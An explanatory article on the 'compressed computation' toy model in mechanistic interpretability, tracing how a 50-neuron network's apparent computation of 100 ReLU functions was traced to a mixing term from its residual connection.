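# Compressed computation toy models and what they demonstrate

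## Computing more functions than there are neurons

Compressed computation is a small experimental set-up for studying neural networks. Researchers train a network to output a simple nonlinear function of each of 100 input numbers, most of which are zero at any one time. The network has only 50 neurons, the only units that can compute anything nonlinear. If it scores better than it could by using each neuron for just one function, a natural explanation is that it shares neurons between functions. That explanation has been disputed since 2025. The dispute matters to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it runs. Many of them suspect that large networks share neurons too, and a neuron that helps compute several functions is hard to explain on its own.

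### The network, its inputs and its score

The networks at the centre of the dispute have one hidden layer. Each neuron in it takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive; otherwise it outputs zero. This rule is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The outputs of the whole network are weighted sums of the neurons' values, so that for an input vector x

h = ReLU(W_in x),  y = W_out h,

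where W_in and W_out are the tables of weights that training adjusts. Take the ReLU away and the two tables multiply into a single one, which can only add and scale. With 50 neurons, then, the network has 50 units that can put a bend in its response, and 100 functions that each need a bend at zero.

Some networks also have a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output: y = x + W_out h. The layer then has to compute only the difference between the input and the target. The original compressed-computation network has a residual connection, which causes most of the later problems.

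Each of the 100 inputs is a feature. In a language model, a feature is a property of the data, such as a text being in French, though the term has no fully satisfactory definition. In a toy model, a network small and artificial enough for close study, the features are the independent input variables. A feature is sparse if it is nonzero only with a small probability p. When a feature is nonzero here, its value is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. At p = 0.02, two of the 100 features are nonzero on average. In the sparsest case, called a one-hot input, exactly one feature is nonzero.

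The usual training loss is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between each output and its target, averaged over all outputs and many inputs. Squaring makes an error of 0.5 count 25 times as much as an error of 0.1. Most targets are zero when p is small, so the mean squared error shrinks with p even if the network handles its features no better. Comparisons across sparsities therefore use the loss per feature, L/p, where L is the mean squared error.

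### Storing features and computing with them

The better-known sense of superposition is about storage. A layer represents features in superposition when it holds more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that some decoder must still be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

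A simple example stores two features in one dimension. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the model stores only h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) then estimates x₁, and ReLU(−h) estimates x₂. If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0, the estimates are 0.7 and 0, which are exactly right, and the method works equally well when only x₂ is active. If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.2 and both estimates are wrong. At p = 0.02, both features are active in only about one in a hundred of the inputs where at least one is active. The ReLU in the read-out is essential. Shi and colleagues report that in this two-feature case a ReLU decoder recovers almost all of the variance as the features become sparser, whereas any linear decoder misses at least half.

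But the read-out uses two ReLUs for two features. That is fine for storage, where only the width of the bottleneck matters. The trick doesn't help when the number of ReLUs is limited.

Suppose that a single neuron has to serve two functions, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), of inputs that may now be negative. Let the neuron compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂). When only x₁ is active, its value is ReLU(x₁), and when only x₂ is active, its value is ReLU(x₂), so one neuron applies the nonlinearity for both. This fails when both are active. For example, with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = −0.4, the neuron's value is 0.2, but the right answers are 0.6 and 0. Even when only one input is active, the neuron's value does not indicate which input produced it, so a read-out that sends the value to both outputs puts a false 0.6 on the second whenever the first is 0.6.

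Redundancy reduces the errors that come from sharing neurons. With four neurons, each of six features can have a different pair. Every neuron adds up the features assigned to it and applies the ReLU, and every output averages its feature's two neurons. If a single feature is active with value 0.6, its two neurons are both 0.6, and so is its output. The one feature that shares no neuron with it gets 0, and the other four get 0.3 each, half the false value they would get if they shared a single neuron with no redundancy. Larger sets that overlap in at most one neuron reduce the false values further, to a fifth of the active feature's value for sets of five. Interference is this error in one feature's output caused by another active feature that shares its neurons. Any scheme that shares neurons to compute more functions has some interference.

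### What counts as computation in superposition

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of superposition by their purpose. Representational superposition only helps to pass information through a narrow layer, while computation in superposition is "actively helpful for efficiently accomplishing the task". *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea from single logic gates to whole small networks packed into a larger one. The definition used in the later dispute comes from both works. A network computes in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than it has neurons, by sharing neurons between functions.

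Any network with 100 outputs gives some answer for each of 100 functions, so whether it computes them depends on how much error is allowed. Hänni and colleagues use a strict standard, requiring a fixed linear read-out to come within a small error ε of the right value on every permitted input. This limits the worst-case error, so a network with a low average error can still fail the standard badly on a few inputs.

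Under that standard, they construct by hand a single layer that computes the logical AND of every pair among n true-or-false features. The layer computes n(n − 1)/2 functions, but its number of neurons grows only as about n^(2/3). Bushnaq and Mendel argue that one large network can contain many small networks if only a few of them run at a time, and that the number that fit grows with the large network's number of weights, not just its number of neurons.

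These results are about very wide networks. According to an August 2025 note on the Bushnaq and Mendel post, part of its mathematics was wrong, but the error did not change the main conclusion much. In the corrected version, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the number of features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of small circuits that a network can run grows only with the square of the width, up to logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that a network able to compute any chosen list of *m* pairwise ANDs needs at least roughly √*m* neurons, and they give an exact construction that comes close to that limit.

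*Circuits in Superposition 2* also narrows the definition to computation across several layers, because the largest error in its construction first appears in the second layer, when signals that have leaked into idle circuits flow back into the active ones. A toy model with one hidden layer does not have this source of error, so its success is evidence about the easier part of the phenomenon.

### The absolute-value network of 2022

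The hand-built networks show what weights could do, but not whether training finds such weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) provided the first evidence on that question. Its best-known model, which is about storage, compresses a vector x into a shorter one, h = Wx, and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b contains a trainable constant for each output. On dense data, the trained network keeps as many features as h has dimensions and drops the rest. As the data becomes sparser, it stores features in opposite pairs, like x₁ and x₂ above, and then in more crowded arrangements.

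Copying the input is a poor test of computation, however. When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer of a copying network, they found that training tends to get around it, for instance by adding positive constants that keep the neurons in the range where a ReLU does nothing. They needed a task that is impossible without a nonlinearity and chose the absolute value, on inputs between −1 and 1:

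h = ReLU(W₁x),  y = ReLU(W₂h + b).

The exact solution uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. Another network had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute only 20 features exactly. Each neuron was used for a single feature when inputs were dense, but when inputs were sparse enough, many neurons were used for several, and the network computed a usable approximation for more features than the exact solution would allow.

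One trained example shows part of the method. A neuron takes feature a with weight 2 and feature b with weight −½, then feeds output a with weight ½ and output b with weight 2. When b is −1, the neuron's value is ½, so output b is correctly 1 and output a gets an error of only ¼. When a is 1, the neuron's value is 2, so output a is correctly 1, but output b gets 4 where it should have 0. Another neuron therefore pushes output b below zero whenever a is active, and the ReLU on the output turns the negative number into 0. Without that ReLU, the negative number would itself be an error, which matters in later models that drop it.

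The 100 output ReLUs, one per feature, also complicate the count. Together with the 40 hidden neurons, they give the network more nonlinear units than functions. Hänni and colleagues make the same observation about ReLU read-outs in general, and they describe the 2022 work as involving "almost no computation". That seems fair for the storage model but somewhat harsh for the absolute-value model, whose hidden neurons clearly do some of the nonlinear computation.

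The training loss also doesn't show how much the sharing helped. Elhage and colleagues weighted the features unequally in the loss, with each counting 0.8 times as much as the one before. The first 20 features carry about 99 per cent of the total weight, so a network that handled those perfectly and ignored the other 80 could have improved its loss only slightly. They warned that losses at different sparsities are not comparable, because changing the sparsity changes the task. They base their case on what the network's weights look like. A cleaner test would weight all features equally in the loss, have no ReLU on the output, and include a score to beat, such as that of the naive solution, which assigns each neuron a different feature and ignores the remaining features.

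### Why a small trained example is worth having

A network with 100 inputs, 50 neurons and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, few enough that a researcher can hope to explain all of them and test the explanation by building a second network from it and comparing the two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, give this as their reason for wanting such models. They also write that, until a concurrent 2026 study by Gibson, there were no toy models in which computation in superposition arose through training. This claim evidently leaves out the absolute-value network. Hand-built examples can't replace trained ones, because their designers chose them for ease of proof, and Bushnaq and Mendel say that real networks probably do not work exactly as their construction does.

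The other use of toy models is to test interpretability methods, which are meant to find the parts of a network that matter. In a large network, nobody knows independently which parts those are, and indirect scores can mislead. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on sparse autoencoders, which search a network's activations for feature directions. Autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. In a toy model, the experimenter chose the features and can check a method's output against them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built the compressed-computation model in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a way of splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. But experimenters can know the features and still be wrong about how the network handles them, and a method can then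 score well by reproducing their mistake.

In January 2025 Braun and colleagues presented a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. They called this "compressed computation" because they were unsure whether it depended on sparse inputs in the way that computation in superposition should. In a rebuttal, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found that the residual connection mixes small amounts of other features into the training targets, and that the network's advantage disappears without this mixing. The rebuttal first appeared in June 2025, became a workshop paper later that year and came out as a preprint in June 2026. In July 2026 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, and argued that the resulting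 network does share its neurons usefully across all 100 functions. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers.

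## The original model: 100 ReLU functions through 50 neurons

Braun and colleagues wanted to test Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, a method that writes a network's weights as a sum of components and is designed to use as few of them as possible on any one input. They could reuse the 2022 model of Elhage and colleagues for a test on storage. They added a model of computation because, they argue, networks trained on realistic tasks may often perform more computations than they have neurons.

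Co-author Lee Sharkey described the model's origins in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). The team wanted to reproduce computation in superposition, and had in mind both Bushnaq and Mendel's theory and the trained 2022 network. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, wondered whether they chose 50 neurons because half of the active inputs are negative, so their ReLU is zero. Sharkey replied that the number was "somewhat arbitrary". The coincidence would not make the task easier, since every feature is positive on some inputs.

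### From input to output

The input x holds the 100 features, each independently active with probability p = 0.01, so on average one is active. About 37 per cent of inputs have no active feature, another 37 per cent have exactly one, and the remaining 26 per cent have two or more, which is the only case where active features have to share neurons with each other.

The neurons do not receive x directly. A fixed random matrix W_E, with 100 rows of 1000 numbers each, first turns x into a longer vector:

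r = W_Eᵀ x.

Each row of W_E is a random direction of length 1 and belongs to one feature. The vector r is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Researchers who study language models call such a vector the residual stream, meaning a running total to which each layer adds its output. Here there is one layer, with 50 ReLU neurons:

h = ReLU(W_in r),  r′ = r + W_out h.

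To read off the answer for a feature, the network measures how far r′ extends along that feature's direction, so y = W_E r′. The readout is the transpose of the embedding. Written out in full, the network is

y = W_E W_Eᵀ x + W_E W_out ReLU(W_in W_Eᵀ x).

The first term is the residual path, which carries the input past the neurons. The second is the contribution of the hidden layer.

Training adjusts only W_in and W_out, which have 50,000 weights each. Braun and colleagues fixed W_E at its random starting values to simplify training and to make it easier to calculate the best score of a network that doesn't share neurons. The 100,000 trainable weights affect the output only through the products W_in W_Eᵀ and W_E W_out, which have 5,000 entries each. The layer can therefore compute exactly what a 50-neuron layer attached directly to the 100 inputs and outputs could. However, the embedding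 makes the features harder to find, because no feature lines up with a single coordinate of the residual stream.

The target for each output is

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

An input of 0.5 should give 1, an input of −0.5 should give −0.5, and an inactive feature should give 0. The residual path approximately supplies the xᵢ term, so the layer mostly needs to compute ReLU(xᵢ). Braun and colleagues trained the network to minimize mean squared error using AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent, with batches of 2,048 inputs and a learning rate that started at 0.003 and decayed.

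### Why the embedding has 1000 dimensions

The copy of the input is only approximate because 100 random directions are not exactly perpendicular. In 1000 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have an inner product of about ±1/√1000, or ±0.03. If only feature 42 is active, with value 1, the residual path puts exactly 1 on output 42 and an error of about ±0.03 on each of the other 99 outputs. The squares of those errors add up to about 0.1. In 100 dimensions, the typical error would be ±0.1 and the squares would add up to about 1, as much as the square of the signal.

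Braun and colleagues give two reasons for using a 1000-dimensional embedding. First, smaller embeddings caused stronger interference and worse performance, whereas with 1000 dimensions the trained network beat the score of one that doesn't share neurons. Second, they wanted to study the noise from the hidden layer. With 1000 dimensions, the noise that gave inactive outputs false values came mostly from that layer rather than the residual path, but this is not true with 100 dimensions.

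The choice of width was reasonable for a test case, where the aim was to obtain a network with a certain property. But it makes the network's good score weaker evidence about computation in general, since the width was chosen partly because it produced that score. The noise check only compared the sizes of two sources of error in the finished network. Even a small source of error can change which weights give the lowest loss, and the residual noise did.

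### The score to beat

The natural comparison is the naive solution, which uses each of the 50 neurons to compute one of the first 50 ReLU functions and ignores the other 50. Braun and colleagues point out that this network is perfect on inputs whose active features are all among the first 50 and poor on all others.

Take an ignored feature and leave out the small errors of the residual path. The network outputs xᵢ, the target is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), and the error is ReLU(xᵢ). If the feature is active, its value is uniform on [−1, 1], which has density ½, so the expected squared error is

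½ ∫₋₁¹ ReLU(x)² dx = ½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.167.

Each feature is active with probability p, and an inactive feature causes no error, so an output without its own neuron has a mean squared error of p/6. The other 50 outputs have their own neurons and no error, so the mean squared error over all 100 outputs is p/12. Dividing by p gives a loss per feature of 1/12, or 0.0833. At p = 0.01 the raw loss is 0.000833, half that of a layer that always outputs zero.

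By the same reasoning, a network that uses k neurons to handle k of the 100 features perfectly and ignores the rest has a loss per feature of (1 − k/100)/6. A loss of 0.06, for example, is what a network would get by using 64 neurons to handle 64 features perfectly and ignoring the other 36.

But the residual path does have errors, which the figure of 0.0833 leaves out. Bhagat and colleagues note that this figure holds only for clean labels and that the naive solution would need adjusting for noise. They keep the line in their plots for comparison with the 2025 work. We can estimate the omitted error. Each output receives noise from 99 other features, with a mean squared weight of 1/1000 each, and an active feature has a mean square of 1/3. This adds 99/3000, or 0.033, to the loss per feature, so the naive solution, placed unchanged in the actual residual network, would have a loss of about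 0.116. A layer can do better by removing part of the noise, which is a different task from computing ReLU functions.

### What training produced

The trained network's loss per feature was about 0.06, clearly lower than 0.0833. If the layer was only computing ReLUs, its 50 neurons did the work of 64 dedicated ones.

The network achieved this without computing any function accurately. When Braun and colleagues set feature 42 to 1 and all others to 0, output 42 was about 1.6 instead of its target of 2. The residual path contributes 1, so the layer added about 0.6 when it should have added 1. (They describe the remaining outputs as "close to 1.0", apparently a slip, since the targets there are 0.) As the feature's value varied from −1 to 1, the output had the right general shape, with a bend at zero, but it fell systematically short.

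They expect that the squared error is responsible. Scaling up W_out would bring output 42 to its target, but it would also scale up the layer's false values on the other 99 outputs. A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that at full strength, where the layer adds exactly 1 to output 42, the squares of the false values add up to F. At a fraction s of full strength, the total squared error is

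(1 − s)² + s²F,

which is smallest at s = 1/(1 + F). If F is 0.67, for example, the best strength is 0.6. The total error is then 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, compared with 0.67 at full strength. This leaves out the residual path's own noise, so the value of F is only illustrative, but it explains why a network with many small false values would do well to answer too weakly.

Similar responses across features also suggested that the neurons shared the computation. When Braun and colleagues repeated the one-hot test for all 100 features and overlaid the response curves, the curves were approximately the same. The naive solution would have produced two groups, with 50 outputs reaching 2 and 50 stopping at 1.

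The other observation came from the weights. For each neuron and each feature, the authors calculated a contribution, defined as the strength with which the neuron reads the feature multiplied by the strength with which it writes to the same feature's output. In the notation used here, neuron k contributes to feature i

(W_E W_out)ᵢₖ × (W_in W_Eᵀ)ₖᵢ.

If feature i is the only active one and is positive, only the neurons that read it with a positive weight fire, and their contributions add up to the slope of the layer's response. In the naive solution, a feature with its own neuron has one contribution of 1, and an ignored feature has none. In the trained network, each feature had sizeable contributions from several neurons, and neurons contributed to several features. For example, five neurons contributing 0.12 each would produce a response of 0.6. Bhagat and colleagues later reproduced the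 pattern in a simplified version of the model, where the contributions for each feature added up to around 70 per cent of the full response.

Braun and colleagues also trained a version with two layers of 25 neurons each. It responded to one-hot inputs in much the same way as the single-layer model, with individual functions spread over neurons in both layers. A follow-up paper, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), used a three-layer version with 51 neurons and 102 features. These deeper models don't test computation in several steps, because each target still needs only one ReLU and no layer has to build on a result from an earlier one.

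The observations suggested what a correct decomposition should look like. Sharkey said on AXRP that it should have 100 components, each reading one input feature into several neurons and writing from them to the matching output. He attributed the network's success to the redundancy of spreading each function over several neurons.

The evidence for that account was indirect. Equal responses and spread-out weights rule out the naive solution, but they do not show that sharing neurons helps to compute ReLUs. A layer that compressed 100 features into 50 random directions and then read them out would also treat all features about equally and use many neurons for each, without computing anything useful. The score seemed to rule out this possibility, because a network that only spreads features over neurons should not beat 0.0833. The case for shared computation therefore depended heavily on the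 source of the improvement from 0.0833 to 0.06.

### Doubts about sparsity

Braun and colleagues used the separate name "compressed computation" because they suspected that their solutions depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. That would make the two "subtly distinct phenomena". Their experiments on the question were more complicated than they had expected, and they left it open.

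The suspicion was serious. When a feature is active at p = 0.01, one other feature is active on average. At p = 0.1, ten others are, and they are much more likely to use some of the same neurons. A network that relies on sharing neurons should therefore get worse as its inputs become denser, and if it doesn't, it is probably doing something else.

In the AXRP interview in June 2025, Sharkey said that the team had become somewhat more confident that the phenomena were similar, but had since moved slightly back. Heimersheim had run experiments on the role of sparsity, which Sharkey called "somewhat inconclusive for now". Filan asked whether the network avoids computing all its functions at once or really computes them all in less space than expected, and Sharkey said they were unsure about exactly that. That month, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that the model "seems to achieve a better loss"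 by using several neurons for each function, and referred readers to Bhagat and colleagues for how it might do so.

According to Bhagat and colleagues, the puzzle about sparsity arose because the 2025 results came from networks that were each evaluated only at the sparsity they were trained on. Moving from p = 0.01 to p = 0.2 on a plot of these results makes the inputs denser, but it also switches to a network trained on dense inputs, which in this model has learned a different solution. Each kind of network beats 0.0833 on the kind of inputs it was trained on, so a line drawn through their scores makes performance look less dependent on sparsity than it is for either network.

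Bhagat and colleagues instead evaluated each trained network over the whole range of p without changing its weights. Networks trained at p below about 0.05 did well on sparse inputs and less well on dense ones, as expected of a network that shares neurons. This result removed the particular reason for doubt that Braun and colleagues had given, but it did not explain the source of the 0.06.

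## The mixing term that the residual connection adds to the task

The lower loss comes from the residual path, which Braun and colleagues call a "noisy identity". The hidden layer has to both correct that path's errors and compute ReLU functions. Bhagat and colleagues separated these two tasks by rewriting the network as a simpler one with no residual connection.

### From the residual connection to the mixing matrix

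Write A for W_in W_Eᵀ, the weights with which the neurons read the 100 features, and B for W_E W_out, the weights with which they write to the 100 outputs. The original network's output minus its target, x + ReLU(x), is then

y − target = W_E W_Eᵀ x + B ReLU(Ax) − x − ReLU(x).

Two of these terms, W_E W_Eᵀ x and x, contain no trainable weights. Moving them next to ReLU(x) gives

y − target = B ReLU(Ax) − [ReLU(x) + (I − W_E W_Eᵀ)x],

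where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. With M = I − W_E W_Eᵀ, this becomes

y − target = B ReLU(Ax) − [ReLU(x) + Mx].

The right-hand side is the error of a plain layer of 50 neurons, with no embedding and no residual connection, whose target is ReLU(x) + Mx. It equals the original error for every input and every choice of weights, so the two networks have the same loss. Bhagat and colleagues call M the mixing matrix, because it adds a little of the other features to each target:

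targetᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ.

The algebra shows that the losses match, but training can still proceed differently, because a gradient step on W_in and W_out changes A and B slightly differently from a step on A and B themselves. The difference seems not to matter in practice, since Bhagat and colleagues reproduced the original results by training the plain layer on the mixed targets.

If two features have embedding directions with an inner product of 0.03, the diagonal entries of M are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are −0.03. For x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = −0.5, the residual path puts 0.8 − 0.015 = 0.785 on the first output and −0.5 + 0.024 = −0.476 on the second. The targets are 1.6 and −0.5, so the neurons have to supply 0.815 and −0.024, which matches ReLU(x) + Mx. Without the mixing term, they would have to supply 0.8 and 0.

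The full matrix has a zero diagonal because every embedding direction has length 1. It is symmetric because the inner product of two directions doesn't depend on their order. That leaves 4,950 different numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√1000, or 0.032. The largest should be about 0.12. Each is small, but an active feature changes the targets of the other 99 features. A hidden layer that always output zero would have a loss per feature of 0.2, with 0.167 from the missing ReLU functions and 0.033 from the mixing term.

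### A fixed matrix that the network can learn

Bhagat and colleagues call the mixing term noise and the targets that contain it noisy labels, but it is not noise in the usual sense. If the experimenters had added a fresh random number to every label, no network could have predicted those numbers, and the lowest achievable loss would have risen by their variance.

The mixing matrix M is generated randomly, but it stays fixed during training because W_E never changes. A given input therefore always has the same mixing terms in its targets. Bhagat and colleagues trained each network on 10,000 non-empty batches of 2,048 inputs, or about 20 million inputs with the same M, which is plenty of data for learning 4,950 numbers. Fifty neurons are too few to reproduce Mx in full, but they can learn part of it.

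It is still surprising that adding something to the task lowers the loss. A reader commenting on the original post by Bhagat and colleagues noted that the hidden layer has to make up for the residual path's errors as well as compute the ReLUs, yet this makes the problem easier. One of the authors agreed, adding that it works only because the errors are made out of x itself.

For example, this can happen when a single neuron serves two features. Suppose both off-diagonal entries of M are m, and one feature is active at a time, with value 1. The targets are (1, m) when feature 1 is active and (m, 1) when feature 2 is active.

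A dedicated neuron reads only feature 1 and writes 1 to the first output and m to the second. It makes no error when feature 1 is active. When feature 2 is active, it outputs nothing and the squared error is 1 + m². The average over the two cases is

(1 + m²)/2.

A shared neuron reads both features and writes (1 + m)/2 to both outputs. Whichever feature is active, its own output is too low by (1 − m)/2 and the other output is too high by the same amount, so the squared error is

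(1 − m)²/2.

The shared neuron is better by exactly m. On clean labels, where m = 0, the two are tied at ½. A positive m favours sharing because the false value that the shared neuron puts on the idle output is now partly correct. When the active feature is negative, both neurons output zero and make the same error, so the comparison doesn't change.

If m is negative, sharing a neuron is worse. But with 100 features, about half of the 4,950 pairs have a positive entry, and training can favour those pairs. The real network shares each neuron among more than two features, and its weights concentrate on about 50 directions that depend on M.

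### Training with and without mixing

In the plain layer, M is part of the task, and the experimenter can replace it. Bhagat and colleagues trained networks with four kinds of M: the matrix that a random embedding would produce, a matrix of independent random numbers, a random matrix made symmetric by copying one half onto the other, and M = 0. With M = 0, the labels are clean and the task is the one the original model seemed to be solving.

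On sparse inputs, every kind of mixing led to a loss below 0.0833, and clean labels did not. This is the most important result in the paper, because a network that computed 100 ReLUs well by sharing neurons should also have gotten below that loss without other features mixed into its targets.

The comparison also shows that the network needs no special geometry from the embedding beyond symmetry. Fully random mixing reproduced the pattern but not the exact losses. The symmetric random matrix came very close to the loss of the embedding-like one, which was the lowest. It still had random numbers on its diagonal, unlike the embedding-like matrix, and when Bhagat and colleagues set these to zero, the losses on sparse inputs almost matched. The two-feature example suggests why symmetry helps. A shared neuron gains from the average of the two entries that link its features, and in a matrix of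 independent numbers these entries often have opposite signs and partly cancel.

For both random kinds of M, Bhagat and colleagues used the scale that gave the lowest loss, and in some experiments they trained the scale together with the weights. The best scale was close to 0.03. It would have been zero if mixing had only made the task harder, so mixing must have helped, even if tuning the scale favored the mixed labels.

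Networks trained on clean labels do beat 0.0833 when the inputs are dense, with p above roughly 0.2. These networks use one neuron for each of about half the features. For each remaining feature, they give all neurons small positive weights to its output. When many features are active, the weighted sum is roughly constant and approximates the average of a ReLU, which is a better guess than zero. Bhagat and colleagues built such a network by hand, and in the dense range it matched or beat the trained ones.

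A constant offset can't account for the sparse results. The best offset, the mean target of p/4, would lower the loss per feature by only p/32 on average, which is 0.0003 at p = 0.01. Bhagat and colleagues found no offset that beat the naive score at p = 0.1 or below.

### Varying the amount of mixing

If the mixing term causes the advantage, the size of the advantage should depend on the amount of mixing. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues drew the entries of M from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and trained a separate network for each value of σ they tested, from 0 to 0.08. Without mixing, the loss was at the naive level. It fell almost linearly as σ increased, reached its lowest point around σ = 0.03, and then rose again.

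The linear fall suggests that the mixing did more than help gradient descent find a good way of computing ReLUs. If that were its only effect, a small amount of mixing might have produced most of the benefit, but it produced only a small part.

The two-feature example explains the general shape. The gain from sharing a neuron is proportional to m, while mixing terms that the neurons fail to reproduce add an error proportional to m². The gain is therefore larger when σ is small, but the error exceeds it when σ is large. This account is rough because it doesn't predict where the lowest point should be.

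In the original model, an embedding with d dimensions gives M a standard deviation σ of about 1/√d, so σ = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 dimensions, σ = 0.03 to about 1,100 and σ = 0.08 to about 156. The original width of 1,000 is therefore close to the width at which the mixing term is most useful.

Bhagat and colleagues call this a coincidence, arguing that Braun and colleagues chose the width for unrelated reasons. That seems too generous, since a width chosen partly because the network beat the naive score is likely to be one where mixing helps. The worse results with narrower embeddings fit the rising part of the curve. Based on the falling part, a much wider embedding, with a more accurate residual path, should also lose most of the advantage, but Braun and colleagues did not report such a result.

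### The naive score when the labels are mixed

As Bhagat and colleagues caution, 0.0833 is the correct naive score only for M = 0. If one leaves the naive solution as it is and mixes the labels, its loss per feature rises to about

0.0833 + 33σ².

For the original embedding this is the 0.116 calculated earlier, and at σ = 0.08 it is 0.29.

Bhagat and colleagues did not work out how to adapt the naive solution to the mixing. One simple change is to have each dedicated neuron also write its feature's mixing terms to the other outputs when it fires. This removes the mixing error for 50 features when they are positive. It doesn't help when those features are negative, because their neurons don't fire, or when the active feature has no neuron. On one-hot inputs, the change lowers the loss per feature from 0.116 to about 0.108.

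The original network's loss of 0.06 is 0.048 lower than that score for dedicated neurons, about twice the gap of 0.023 that Braun and colleagues measured in 2025. A network whose loss rises above 0.0833 at a large σ may therefore still be doing better than dedicated neurons would on the same labels.

On the task it was actually given, the original model does benefit from sharing its neurons, but this benefit depends on the overlap that the mixing term creates between the targets. Computation in superposition is supposed to work without such overlap, so the network trained with M = 0 is the test for it. The right score to beat there is 0.0833, and that network did not beat it on sparse inputs.

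### Moving a trained network to clean labels

Training on clean labels might also fail because a good solution for M = 0 exists but gradient descent can't find it. The mixing term could then help by leading training towards weights that compute all 100 ReLUs, even if it contributes nothing to the quality of the result. Bhagat and colleagues report that their predecessors suspected something similar, namely that the residual connection was necessary because of the training dynamics but was not the source of the lower loss.

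If the mixing term is needed only to find the solution, a network that has already found it should no longer need the term. Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixed labels until it had the low loss, then switched the labels to M = 0 and continued training from the same weights. The loss immediately rose to the naive level or above, and further training did not restore the advantage.

The sudden rise in loss is weak evidence on its own, because any network trained with mixing will still correct for it immediately after the switch to clean labels, which have none. This correction would add 0.033 to the loss of a network that had reproduced the mixing terms perfectly. If that network's error on the ReLUs themselves were 0.06, its loss on clean labels would start at 0.093, above the naive score, even though it computed the ReLUs well.

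The continued training is more informative. Unnecessary corrections are errors that gradient descent can reduce, so a network with a good shared method for computing ReLUs should have kept the method and unlearned the corrections. Its loss would then have fallen back towards 0.06. Instead, the loss stayed at the naive level, which is strong evidence that the network had no such method.

The 2025 post says that this experiment "conclusively ruled out" the training-dynamics explanation, while the 2026 paper says only that the experiment ruled it out. The more modest wording is better, because the experiment shows only that gradient descent does not reach or hold a better solution when it starts from the network that looked most promising. Training runs can't settle whether any choice of weights could beat 0.0833 on clean labels, which is a mathematical question about the squared error.

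## What the trained network learns from the mixing term

If the low loss comes from M, the trained weights should be related to M. Bhagat and colleagues looked for that relation in the plain layer, the version of the model with no embedding and no residual connection. They found several regularities, though they did not fully reverse-engineer the network. A short calculation explains most of these regularities.

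### The directions that the neurons use

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If an input pattern is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 0.4, the mixing term adds 0.4 times that pattern to the targets, and if the eigenvalue is −0.4, it subtracts the same amount. The original model's mixing matrix is symmetric, so it has 100 eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Its diagonal is zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero, and about half of them are positive.

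Each neuron reads one direction, given by its row of W_in, and writes another, given by its column of W_out. Bhagat and colleagues compared these directions with the eigenvectors of M. Both the read and write directions lie mostly in the space spanned by the 50 of M's 100 eigenvectors that have positive eigenvalues. They found the same pattern with the top 50 singular vectors of I + M, which is expected because adding I raises every eigenvalue by 1 and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

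They also left out the ReLU and multiplied the two weight matrices into a single linear map, W_out W_in. They applied this map to each eigenvector and measured how closely the result matched the original direction. About 50 eigenvectors kept their direction, and the similarity dropped sharply after that.

A drop at 50 means little by itself, because a layer with 50 neurons can't pass on more than 50 dimensions, whatever it has learned. The choice of dimensions matters more. The naive solution keeps 50 of the 100 features, chosen independently of M. About half of each eigenvector's squared length would survive, giving every eigenvector a cosine similarity of about √½, or 0.71, with no drop anywhere. The trained network instead separates the eigenvectors by their eigenvalues.

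The individual entries of W_out W_in also correlate strongly with those of M, except that the diagonal entries are larger by a roughly constant amount. Bhagat and colleagues found that W_in is mostly non-negative and that both weight matrices are sparse, with a few large entries among many small ones.

### One active feature at a time

The non-negative W_in makes the network easy to analyse on one-hot inputs. Suppose W_in has no negative entries and only feature j is active, with value v. If v is positive, every neuron receives a sum that is zero or positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the output is v times column j of W_out W_in. If v is negative, every neuron receives a sum that is zero or negative, so the output is zero.

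The ReLU therefore acts as a switch for the whole layer, so every output bends at zero whatever the other details of the weights. On one-hot inputs, any layer with non-negative input weights produces such bends. The similar ReLU-shaped curves that Braun and colleagues measured for all 100 features are therefore not enough to show 100 separate nonlinear computations. The hard part is sending each feature's value to the right output, because 100 different signals have to pass through 50 neurons.

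For positive v, the target is v times column j of I + M, where I comes from the ReLU term and M from the mixing term. The best weights for positive inputs therefore bring W_out W_in as close as possible to I + M. For negative v, only the mixing term remains in the target, but the layer outputs zero, so it does not fit this term.

### A network built from the mixing matrix

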